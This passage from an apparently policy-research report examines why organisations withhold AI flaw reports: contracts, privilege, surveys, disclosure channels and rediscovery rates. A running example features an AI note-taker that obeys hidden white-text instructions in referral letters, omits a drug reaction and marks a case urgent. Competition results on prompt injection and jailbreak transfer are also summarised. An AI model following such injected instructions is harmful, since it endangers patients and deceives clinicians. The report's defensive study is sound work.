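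Contracts are often a bigger obstacle than trade secret law. Under the US statute, a person who learns a trade secret under a duty of secrecy misappropriates it by disclosing it, and a confidentiality clause creates that duty. The clause can bind a hospital that buys the note-taker or an outside tester who gets early access to it. It can also cover far more than trade secrets. If a hospital promises to keep "all information about the product's performance" confidential and then shares some of it, the supplier can sue for breach of contract without showing that the information had any economic value. Some contracts between suppliers and hospitals do restrict what customers may say, sometimes broadly.

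A contract can also restrict testing. The Directive allows someone who lawfully has a product to learn its secrets by studying or testing it. If the product is not available to the public, this applies only if the tester has no valid duty to refrain. A supplier that sells only to hospitals could try to write such a duty into the licence.

Both legal systems have exceptions, and the American one is narrow. Under section 1833 of the U.S. Code (2018), an individual is immune from trade secret claims for disclosing a secret to a government official or an attorney, if they do so in confidence and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A nurse could tell a state health department that the supplier has lied about its testing. The immunity would not cover a message to nurses at another hospital. It might not cover a report to the department about the white type either, since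 a product can have a serious flaw even if no one has broken the law.

The Directive's *Exceptions* article goes further by requiring courts to dismiss a claim against someone who disclosed a secret in exercising the right to freedom of expression and information. Courts must also dismiss a claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, even if they did not reveal it to an official. Here, too, a flaw alone is not obviously misconduct, although a supplier's decision to hide a dangerous flaw from its customers might be. Anyone relying on the exception may also have to wait for a court to decide whether it applies.

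### Lawsuits, antitrust, securities and data protection

When a hospital warns others about a fault in an AI tool, it creates a dated record that it knew about the fault. US courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. If a hospital writes in March that its AI note-taker leaves out drug reactions, a patient harmed there in May can use the message to show that the hospital knew. This risk exists even if the message contains no trade secret and goes only to hospitals that keep it confidential, because a court can order the sender to produce it.

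*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) discusses Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which stops a plaintiff from using a safety measure taken after an injury to argue that the defendant was at fault. The rule aims to avoid punishing people for fixing things. But an incident report may also list repairs that the organisation considered and rejected, and a rule of this kind may not cover those.

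Antitrust law is a smaller problem. Competitors can break it by exchanging prices or agreeing not to compete, and describing an attack involves neither. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI suppliers could still face antitrust problems because many flaws have no patch. Suppliers discussing a flaw that none of them can fix might agree to withdraw a feature until somebody finds a solution, which could be good for patients but would also be an agreement among competitors about what to sell.

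Securities law forces companies to disclose some incidents publicly, but it can also discourage them from sharing warnings privately. Since 2023, companies with shares traded in the US have had to tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Investors mostly need to know the financial effects, and the rule does not require technical details that would hamper the response. The rule also gives lawyers a reason to check every private warning, because a company that tells other firms an incident was serious looks bad if it never told shareholders. Musser and colleagues list securities rules, privacy law and product liability among the laws that already apply to AI in ways that courts and regulators have not fully clarified. This uncertainty gives lawyers good reason to advise against sending a message when they can't predict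 how a court will read it.

Data protection law applies because the most useful logs often contain personal data. A hospital needs a legal basis to send the original letter to other hospitals, and EU law has stricter rules for health data. Removing the patient's name may not make the letter anonymous if it describes a rare disease. Often the recipients don't need the real patient's details, so the hospital can paste the white text into a letter about an invented patient, check that the note-taker still fails, and share that letter instead. This takes a few hours and works unless the flaw depends on something unusual in the real file.

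### Why breach lawyers discourage written reports

Attorney–client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice out of a lawsuit. It can extend to experts the lawyer hires to help give that advice. A related protection, work-product immunity, covers material people prepare because they expect to be sued. So after a cyberattack, a company that wants these protections has its lawyer hire the technical investigators. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

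To find out how this affects security, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

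Many of the lawyers blamed recent decisions in which courts refused to treat such reports as privileged, especially a 2020 ruling about a breach at the bank Capital One. One lawyer said the share of cases that produced a written report had fallen from about 75% before that ruling to 25% or less.

Lawyers also edit the reports that investigators do write. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing over whether he could write that a server was vulnerable. Lawyers often edited the recommendations too. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the client makes three, one lawyer explained, the other six become evidence of negligence after the next attack. Several lawyers were more willing to ask for a full report when the company had behaved well, so the written record leans towards incidents with less to learn from.

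A company with a complete report still has a reason to withhold it, because giving privileged material to an outsider can end the privilege. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes an exception for certain exchanges, but the lawyers in the study often refused to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police. One complained that opposing lawyers wouldn't even share indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other companies recognise the same attacker.

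The study has limits, some of which Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. Interviews can't show how common a practice is or prove what causes it. The sample drew heavily on firms that insurers send work to, and lawyers at such firms were the most likely to forbid reports. The study covered cyberattacks in general, mostly under US law. A hospital whose AI note-taker leaves out a drug reaction may not call a breach lawyer unless someone is hurt.

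The findings on tests done before any incident may apply better to AI. Courts rarely treat routine security tests as privileged. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer, failed to keep its 2013 and 2014 technology audits out of a lawsuit about a 2015 breach. Knowing that courts rarely protect such tests, several of the lawyers tried to prevent assessments that would make a client's security look bad. An AI developer's pre-launch tests would probably get no more protection, and its lawyers would have the same reason to worry about the results.

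Privilege thus affects whether the data exist at all, as well as whether organisations withhold them. Laws that protect companies when they share incident reports can't help if the companies' lawyers made sure that nobody wrote any.

### Is trade secrecy the main obstacle?

Organisations that use AI systems can probably share useful warnings without revealing trade secrets. A hospital could warn others: "The current version of this note-taker follows instructions hidden in white text in imported letters. Ours marked a case as urgent and left out a drug reaction. Instructing it to ignore commands in letters did not help, but switching off letter imports did." This describes the symptom, the conditions, a failed safeguard and a workaround, but includes no weights, training data or code. If the hospital tried the safeguard itself, it can also share the knowledge that it failed, which lawyers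 call negative know-how, provided that its contract with the supplier allows it.

Suppliers and developers have more to protect. The supplier's explanation of why two filters failed would help a rival build a better product, and the developer may have to describe how it trained the model in order to explain a flaw. These are real secrets, but they belong to the part of the record that shows the cause, and an organisation can withhold that part while still reporting the symptom. Bieringer and colleagues treat intellectual property as a serious obstacle, but they also observe that attacks on AI are generally independent of the particular model. If so, a description of the attack can often help other organisations even when the model stays secret.

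At the workshop that Musser and colleagues summarised, participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges but faced bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers. The policy barriers might include trade secrecy, but participants apparently did not emphasise it.

Security can also be a reason to withhold information. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* accepts that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder, but warns against relying on it as the main defence. The case for withholding is stronger for AI flaws that nobody can patch. It justifies leaving the exact wording of a working attack out of a public report, but not keeping other hospitals from learning that they should check their letters. Trade secret law applies a different test, which is whether a competitor could profit from the information. It may therefore protect a harmless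 filter design, but it doesn't protect a dangerous attack that criminals already trade with each other.

"Trade secret" is also a convenient reason to give. Nobody outside can check the claim unless it reaches a court, and it sounds better than admitting to a fear of being sued. The details an organisation leaves out may be more informative than the reason it gives. A company worried about competitors would share the symptom and hide the design, whereas one worried about lawsuits or its reputation would hide the symptom, the date and anything that suggests it should have known better. The breach lawyers' edits fit the second pattern much better. They cut statements that a server was vulnerable, and they cut lists of repairs that the client might not make. Some wouldn't share the traces left by attackers, which are very unlikely to be the victim's trade secrets. But Schwarcz and colleagues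 were studying privilege, so they were likely to hear more about lawsuits than about competitors.

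## What surveys, interviews and audits of reporting channels show

Asking organisations is the simplest way to find out whether they keep AI failures to themselves. The study of breach lawyers did this for ordinary cyberattacks, but there is less evidence for AI. Researchers have asked small groups of experts for their impressions, and security companies have surveyed potential customers. Other researchers have examined the forms, inboxes and policies for reporting AI flaws.

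### What experts said in 2022 and 2026

The workshop that Musser and colleagues summarised took place in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They write that organisations rarely shared what they knew about vulnerabilities or attacks with peers, other companies in the supply chain, users or government, but they give no figure. There may have been few real attacks to report, because most knowledge of AI vulnerabilities at the time came from academic research, security companies and firms' own test teams. Many participants also thought that organisations shouldn't tell the public about every vulnerability.

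Participants blamed bureaucracy, policy and culture, as well as the lack of any network for exchanging such information. That last complaint is now partly out of date, because the Frontier Model Forum gives some of the leading developers a place to coordinate. Gekker and colleagues (2026) still see gaps in who takes part and in how deeply the Forum deals with security.

Gekker and colleagues also had experts rank what the field should do next. "Advance information and incident sharing" came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, out of several dozen candidates. To get there, they first interviewed five people (they had invited thirty) and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met in a workshop, added to the list and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven of the fourteen came from industry, four from government and three from civil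 society. Another seven experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. Cost-effectiveness was then

average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance scores, the researchers converted each 5 to 100, 4 to 10, 3 to 1, 2 to 0 and 1 to −10. A single person who gives a project a 5 can therefore move it a long way up the list.

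The second-place ranking supports the claim about withholding less than it appears to. After the scoring, the researchers merged three projects under one heading. The project that came second was about governments sharing threat intelligence with AI developers, which has little to do with a hospital or a supplier withholding information about its own failures. An ISAC-like body for AI, which is much closer to the subject, came seventh with an average of 37.89. That average is possible only if nine people scored the project and three of them gave it a 5. If one of the four who gave it a 4 had given it a 5 instead, it would have come first.

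The remaining project, which was to recommend protocols for sharing incidents, ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ISAC-like body scored about a seventh as high on that measure.

Some authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The recommendations they say are good for their business concern areas such as testing, auditing and standards, so the conflict probably matters less here. A bigger limitation is that the scores measure what experts would like to see, and an expert can support an exchange without knowing of any organisation that is withholding information.

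### Surveys about concealed breaches

The most direct figure on concealment comes from a yearly survey by HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI models and so has a commercial interest in the findings. HiddenLayer (2026) reported that 53% of respondents admitted they had withheld breach reporting for fear of backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. According to the landing page for HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the sample included more than 500 security professionals.

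The 53% figure is ambiguous because "withheld breach reporting" could describe a hospital that broke a legal duty to notify its patients or a security manager who left a minor event out of a slide for her boss. The announcement also combines the act and the motive in one number, so it is unclear whether the figure includes people who kept quiet on a lawyer's advice.

The breaches may not all have involved AI, either. In the same survey, 31% of organisations did not know whether they had had an AI breach in the past 12 months, so at most 69% could have known of one. If the 53% meant AI breaches in that period, at least three-quarters of the organisations that knew would have had a breach and hidden it. That's possible, but it seems more likely that many respondents were thinking of ordinary breaches or earlier years.

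HiddenLayer's definition of an AI breach is also broad. In an earlier edition, it reported that 45% of respondents traced breaches to malware in models from public repositories, 33% to chatbots and 21% to third-party applications. Malware in a model file is a real danger, but it's much closer to an infected e-mail attachment than to a note-taker that follows instructions in a referral letter. The results also vary between editions. HiddenLayer (2024) found that 77% of companies had identified a breach of their AI in the past year, so at most 23% had found none or didn't know. Two years later, 31% didn't know. Companies might have become less sure, or the shift might come from a different set of respondents or a differently worded question.

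Another problem is that the respondents are individuals, while the claim is about organisations. Several respondents may work for the same large company, and someone who has withheld a report may have done so at a previous employer.

A second vendor survey has a clearer question but is less relevant to this topic. ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Breaches Go Unreported as AI-Driven Threats Surge, 2025 Report Finds* (2025) describes a survey by VikingCloud, another security company. In that survey, 48% of cybersecurity leaders had not told their boards about material breaches in the past year, and about 22% admitted to concealing five or more incidents. They mainly feared punishment by the board and damage to the company's reputation or finances.

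This survey was about cyber breaches in general, but it points to a problem that the economic models leave out because they treat a firm as a single decision-maker weighing the costs and benefits of sharing. If the security team hides a breach from the board, the board can't decide whether to warn other firms. A law that protects the company from lawsuits also doesn't help an employee who is afraid of losing her job.

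Both sponsors gain from alarming numbers, so their surveys may overstate the problem. On the other hand, people tend to under-report their own misconduct, even anonymously, which would push the figures down. Nobody can say which effect is larger. The surveys are reasonable evidence that concealment is common enough for many professionals to admit to it, and poor evidence for any particular percentage. The 31% who did not know whether they'd had an AI breach may be the more useful finding, since admitting ignorance is embarrassing in its own way and it fits what Musser and colleagues heard about weak detection. (HiddenLayer also sells tools for finding out.)

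The reasons people give for withholding data are fairly consistent. Respondents mention backlash, punishment and reputation, and *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a paper on India, similarly lists loss of client confidence and reprisals by regulators among the barriers to disclosure. Trade secrecy doesn't appear in the reported survey answers. Its absence fits the pattern in the breach lawyers' edits, though respondents can only choose from the reasons a questionnaire lists.

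### Where a finder can send a report

If the hospital's IT department wants to report the white type, it first has to find out where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to developers (one each to Anthropic and Google, two to OpenAI). The others belong to public bodies and security organisations such as CERT and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, to databases such as the AI Incident Database, and to the OECD, whose reporting framework some countries already use internally.

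The developers' four forms accept reports only about the developer's own systems. To use one, the hospital would have to know whose model runs inside the note-taker, which the supplier may never have told it. The other eight systems cover any company's product, but some accept only vulnerabilities and some accept only incidents. The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest has 53.

| Feature | Systems with it, out of 12 |
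|---|---|
| The reporter can stay anonymous | 3 |
| There is a route to making the flaw public | 9 |
| The operator has a process for sharing reports with other affected parties | 8 |

Longpre and colleagues checked whether the operator of each form had a process for sharing and coordination, and eight of the twelve did, but they did not count how many reports the operators had passed on. Three of the eight forms belong to AI developers. The same paper finds little evidence that developers make reports public or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same vulnerability. Both findings can be true because a developer can have a procedure for warning a software supplier or a government agency and still tell its rivals nothing.

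Finding "little evidence" of sharing is also weaker than finding evidence that developers don't share. A comparison of public forms and policies would miss reports that two developers exchanged in confidence. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and nine of the experts worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of those nine might well have known about any regular sharing between competitors, though they might not have been free to say so.

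The consultation produced clearer evidence about people outside the companies. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and fewer still knew of coordinators such as CERT. Researchers who had found a flaw affecting several developers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report it, and often they would have to fill in several different forms. Some people post such findings on social media instead. If a researcher gives up after one form, the other developers are not told unless the first developer passes the report on, and Longpre and colleagues suspect that competition discourages this.

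This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The finder is willing to share the information, but it reaches only one of the companies that need it.

### A single form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built a tool, FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the tool blocks the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing such evidence can be a crime. The first two answers determine which of four kinds of report the person will write and which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

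The tool then turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems the reporter named. The reporter can just download the file, or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. By default, the tool keeps no central store of reports, which lowers the risk that somebody steals a collection of unpatched flaws.

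This could work rather well for the white-type case. The hospital could send one report to the note-taker's supplier, the model's developer and CERT, so none of them would have to decide whether to inform the others. Reluctance to help competitors would then not stop the information from being shared.

FLARE-AI works only for flaws that somebody outside the company finds and is free to report. A developer whose own tests reveal a flaw has no more reason to report it through FLARE-AI than to write to its rivals directly, and a hospital whose contract forbids it to discuss the product's performance still can't send anything. The tool does not produce filings in the formats that regulators require. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that no secure, standard system existed for reporting AI incidents that involve sensitive data. Even with a form that sends copies to several organisations, the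 patient's details must still be removed first.

It is not known whether FLARE-AI increases reporting. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes such as adding an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues did not measure the effect on the number of reports or on how quickly recipients deal with them, and leave that to future work. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe.

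### What AI vendors are willing to hear about

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* audited the published policies of 264 AI vendors to see which reports each would accept from outsiders. The researchers took the vendors from the market research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, because many firms that advertise AI hardly use it. For each vendor, they searched a collection of standard security contact files, the main bug bounty platforms (websites where companies pay outsiders to report flaws) and the wider web, and then checked the vendor's own site.

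The researchers found a policy or at least a contact address for 168 of the 264 vendors and nothing for the other 96. They sorted the vendors into three groups: 17% proactive, 44% silent and 39% restrictive. Vendors in the same group were often in quite different situations.

| Group | Vendors | What an outsider finds |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 9 | Encouragement to report AI flaws, with definitions, examples or testing guides |
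| Proactive | 29 | AI products or flaws on the ordinary list, with little explanation |
| Proactive | 8 | No reward, but a separate address for AI problems |
| Silent | 66 | A security policy that doesn't mention AI |
| Silent | 49 | The same, on a platform whose form has a category for AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 96 | No reporting channel |
| Restrictive | 7 | An explicit refusal to take reports about AI |

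"Restrictive" is a misleading label for most of the vendors in that group. Only seven of the 103 turn AI reports away. The others have no channel that the researchers could find, so they could not distinguish a young company that has never thought about security from one that would rather not know. Vendors labelled "silent" may still be willing to fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention AI in its security policy but had fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection.

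Two researchers independently coded 100 of the 422 policy passages about AI, and their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This score covers the coding of passages, not the sorting of vendors into the three groups.

What a vendor accepts depends a lot on how the finder describes the problem. Among policies that took a position, ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it. Three accepted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and eight refused them. One accepted hallucinations, where a model makes things up, and six refused them. The hospital has a fair chance of a hearing if it reports "hidden text in a letter controls your product", but if it reports only what the doctor saw, "your product wrote an incomplete note", a vendor might well treat this as unreliable output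 and close the case. The reasons vendors gave for exclusions included that the behaviour was expected, that it had no demonstrable effect on security, and that nobody could reproduce it.

The maker of the hospital's note-taker may be less open to reports than the average vendor in the audit. Gartner's lists favour established products, and a preliminary look at smaller firms that build on off-the-shelf AI components suggested that they had not yet adopted policies for AI flaws. Such a firm might also be unable to fix the flaw. The researchers therefore recommend that application makers either forward reports to the developer of the underlying model or tell researchers which model they use. The findings will also age quickly, since the researchers counted 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025, most of them recent.

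But the audit has a more basic limitation as evidence of withholding, because a disclosure policy covers the reports a vendor receives, not what it shares with other companies. A vendor could pay for every report and fix every flaw without telling another company, or have no public channel and still brief its competitors regularly. A vendor without a channel is more likely to never learn of a flaw, so the 96 vendors without one are better evidence for the "undetected" explanation than for the "withheld" one.

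### What public incident databases can count

Public lists of AI incidents are a poor guide to what organisations withhold, because they begin with what somebody has already made public. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from journalists, researchers and the public and relies heavily on news reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses machine learning to find incidents in the news. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* observes that a monitor working this way cannot pick up the internal, commercially sensitive failures that matter most to a telecom operator, such as an AI system that misconfigures part of a network.

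The hospital's near miss would not appear in either of them, because there was nothing for newspapers to report. If a patient died and the family went to court, the case would probably appear within days of the first article, with the hospital's name but very little about white type.

News coverage also affects which kinds of failure seem common. The vendor audit linked 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database to companies in its sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of them, and misinformation another 15%. The researchers warn that misinformation may be over-represented, because people spread it to get attention and its political importance attracts journalists. Well-known companies also dominate, with OpenAI accounting for about a fifth of company mentions.

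The databases can still prove that a given kind of failure has happened, provide a minimum count, and let other organisations look up cases similar to their own. They are much less useful for measuring trends. About 45% of the incidents in the audit's data date from 2023 and 2024, which could be because AI failed more often, more people used it, or more journalists wrote about it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closest to using such data to measure corporate silence. It compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This can show that a company didn't tell its investors about a type of risk that had already led to an incident reported in the press. But when a filing omits a risk, the comparison can't show whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company didn't disclose the cost. Private companies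 don't make these filings, so the study leaves out OpenAI, which has more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The study also covers only incidents that outsiders already knew about.

The overlap between two incident databases can be used to estimate how many incidents there are in total, but the estimate would at best cover newsworthy incidents. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if one database listed 1,000 incidents, another listed 800 and 400 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 2,000. This assumes that every incident has some chance of getting into each database, but an incident that no outsider hears about has practically no chance of getting into either.

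### Evidence from the senders only

The evidence is enough to conclude that withholding is not rare. Security professionals admit to it, breach lawyers describe how they help with it, and researchers who looked for sharing between AI developers found little. Nobody knows how much organisations withhold, because nobody has compared a sample of their internal records with what outsiders received. It is also unclear how much of the silence is deliberate, because nearly a third of organisations in one survey could not say whether they'd had an AI breach, and more than a third of vendors had no address for receiving reports.

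None of this evidence measures whether withholding information harmed other organisations. The surveys covered whether people had kept quiet, and the audits examined the channels they might have used to report problems. To measure the harm, researchers would have to ask organisations that later had incidents whether anyone else already knew the cause, and what they would have done with a warning. Many could not answer the first question because those who knew had not told them.

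## How often the same flaw is found more than once

If withholding makes organisations pay to find flaws that others already know about, different parties should often find the same flaw. Researchers can measure how often this happens without knowing why anyone withheld information. They take a set of flaws known to one party and count how many somebody else finds independently within a fixed time. The share found again is the rediscovery rate.

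Suppose two teams test the hospital's note-taker for a month without talking to each other. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has rediscovered 30% of the first team's flaws, while the first team has found 40% of the second's. Both rates would probably rise if they tested for another month.

The rate also depends on how many people are looking. If each of ten teams independently has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in a month, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A flaw in a popular product can therefore have a high rediscovery rate even if it is hard to find.

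### Estimating how many flaws remain

The two lists also give an estimate of how many flaws the note-taker has in total. This is the fish-counting method again, known as capture–recapture. The second team found 30% of the flaws on the first team's list. If it is just as good at finding flaws that the first team missed, its 30 flaws should be 30% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain.

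This estimate is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others. In the next example, the product has 140 flaws, but the two lists have the same lengths and overlap as before.

| | In the product | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Hard flaws | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws, so their findings overlap more and they seem to have covered more of the product than they have. The estimate can also be too high. If the first team tests mostly letters and the second mostly recorded consultations, they might have only four flaws in common, and the formula would give 300. And, as with incidents that never become public, the estimate leaves out flaws that neither team could ever find.

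The teams also have to work independently. Ozment, in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, criticises models of ordinary software flaws for assuming that discoveries are independent. People use similar tools, and when somebody publishes a new type of flaw, others look for more of that type. Both make rediscovery more common and lower the estimated total number of flaws.

The example also shows why a rediscovery rate is a poor measure of wasted work. The second team rediscovered half of the first team's easy flaws but only a tenth of its hard ones. If an easy flaw takes a day to find and a hard one takes a month, the two hard duplicates wasted two months, compared with ten days for the ten easy ones.

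### What bug records show about ordinary software

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that software contains so many flaws that two people will rarely find the same one. If he was right, looking for flaws and reporting them could do more harm than good, because attackers would probably not have found those flaws on their own but could learn about them from the patches.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to measure how often people independently found the same flaw. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws. For 14 of them (7.7%), two or three people had found the flaw independently, which Ozment confirmed from their published reports or by e-mail. Three people reported one flaw to Microsoft between 6 May and 7 July 2004, and Microsoft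 released the patch on 13 July. Ozment thought his figure was probably too low, because Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch and might not have credited everyone who reported a flaw in that time.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a much larger set of records from four software projects. It included only serious flaws and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

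| Software | Period | Flaws in sample | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Second reports tended to come quickly. Within a month of the first report, someone else had reported 13.9% of the Android flaws, and within three months this had risen to 20.2%. For Chrome, the figures were 6.9% and 9.5%.

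The low OpenSSL rate may partly reflect poor record-keeping. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security company independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the two rediscoveries in the table don't include Heartbleed, the most famous of the period. Herr and colleagues think their overall rate is also too low for flaws in general, because people seem to rediscover minor flaws more often. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, told them that its customers received duplicate reports for 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one severity level lower.

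Other problems could make the rates too high. Some people send in the same flaw under several names to collect more than one reward. Others may have followed a well-known researcher's hints about where to look, in which case they didn't find the flaw independently.

Most of these duplicates arose without anyone improperly withholding information. The first finder had told the developer, the developer was working on a fix, and a second finder, who couldn't know this, did the same work again. So the 12.7% is better attributed to the agreed delay in coordinated disclosure than to concealment. Duplicate reports stop once the developer publishes a fix, but this doesn't prove that publication prevented repeated work, because few people bother to report a flaw that is already public.

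### Why RAND's rate was lower

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. They used data on 207 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, dating from 2002 to 2016. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had obtained the data from a private group that it calls BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. The median rate was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year. Over the full 14 years, it was about 40%.

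The studies started from different flaws. Somebody had found and chosen to report every flaw in the public bug records, so other people who report bugs had a fair chance of finding it too. BUSBY's specialists were looking for flaws they could exploit, often by methods that bug hunters don't use. The public records therefore probably contain more of the flaws that are easy to find. Herr and colleagues also note that only about 127 of RAND's exploits had accurate dates, and that outsiders can't check the data because they are secret.

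Part of the gap seems to come from how Ablon and Bogart did the calculation. They also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public, using a model in which the risk of exposure stays constant. That average implies that the chance of exposure in the first year is

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%

This is more than twice RAND's headline rate of 5.76% and close to the 12.7% from the public bug records. For the lifetime estimate, the researchers used only exploits with a known discovery date whose flaws were clearly either still secret or public. For the headline rate, they also included exploits of unknown status and those that had stopped working because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons, then took the median across the years. RAND's data therefore seem compatible with a yearly rate of about 6% to 13%, depending on how one treats the doubtful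 cases.

Neither study could count discoveries that stayed secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND measured how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often hostile intelligence services find them. If a foreign agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and told nobody, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered.

A low rediscovery rate may also mean either that software contains very many flaws or that the flaws are very hard to find, as one slide suggests in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation of both studies by Ablon, Herr and colleagues. If there are very many flaws, a warning about one gives little protection, because an attacker can use another. If flaws are hard to find, few others will find the same one, but a warning saves a lot of work for anyone who would otherwise have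 had to look for it.

RAND's figures may not be the better guide to AI flaws, even though a company that keeps an AI flaw to itself is in much the same position as BUSBY. The median exploit survived about five years, and few companies will still be using today's AI model in five years. Many more people can also look for AI flaws, since an attack may need nothing more than ordinary writing. Neither study can supply the rate λ in the repeat-incident formula, because a flaw can harm a hospital even if nobody there ever finds it.

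### Attacks that transfer between AI models

For AI systems, most of the evidence is about transfer, meaning whether an attack that works on one model also works on another. Zou and colleagues reported such transfer in 2023. Two large public competitions have since tested it on AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as e-mail or a patient database.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports on the first. Over about four weeks in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. They competed for $171,800 in prizes and didn't know which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.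 Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in outside material as the referral letter did, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and direct attacks in 5.7%.

The researchers then tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on less robust ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack could be reused in different settings by changing only the request. It worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and for 33% on each of Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Most attacks suited only a particular model and task.

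The researchers also built a test set of 4,700 successful attacks and ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Depending on the model, a single attempt led to a rule violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With 10 to 100 attempts, most models failed on nearly all of them. The attacks also worked well on the two models from outside the competition, although no participant had designed an attack for them.

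*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition, limited to indirect attacks, in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and met a test of concealment. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the weakest. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

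These results help settle a disagreement among sources discussed earlier. Bieringer and colleagues wrote that attacks on AI are generally independent of the particular model, whereas Musser and colleagues warned that attacks may not transfer even between versions of the same model. In the competitions, attacks often transferred from strong models to weak ones but seldom from weak to strong.

This also makes an exchange between developers harder to organise than the ten-firm game suggests. In the game, each firm's report was worth the same to every other firm. Here the developer of the most robust model has the most useful reports, because what breaks its model will probably break its competitors' models too. But most of what its competitors know doesn't apply to its own model, so access to their reports gives it little reason to join. A hospital that uses a weak model has the most to gain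 from joining, but its own reports will mainly help others with equally weak models.

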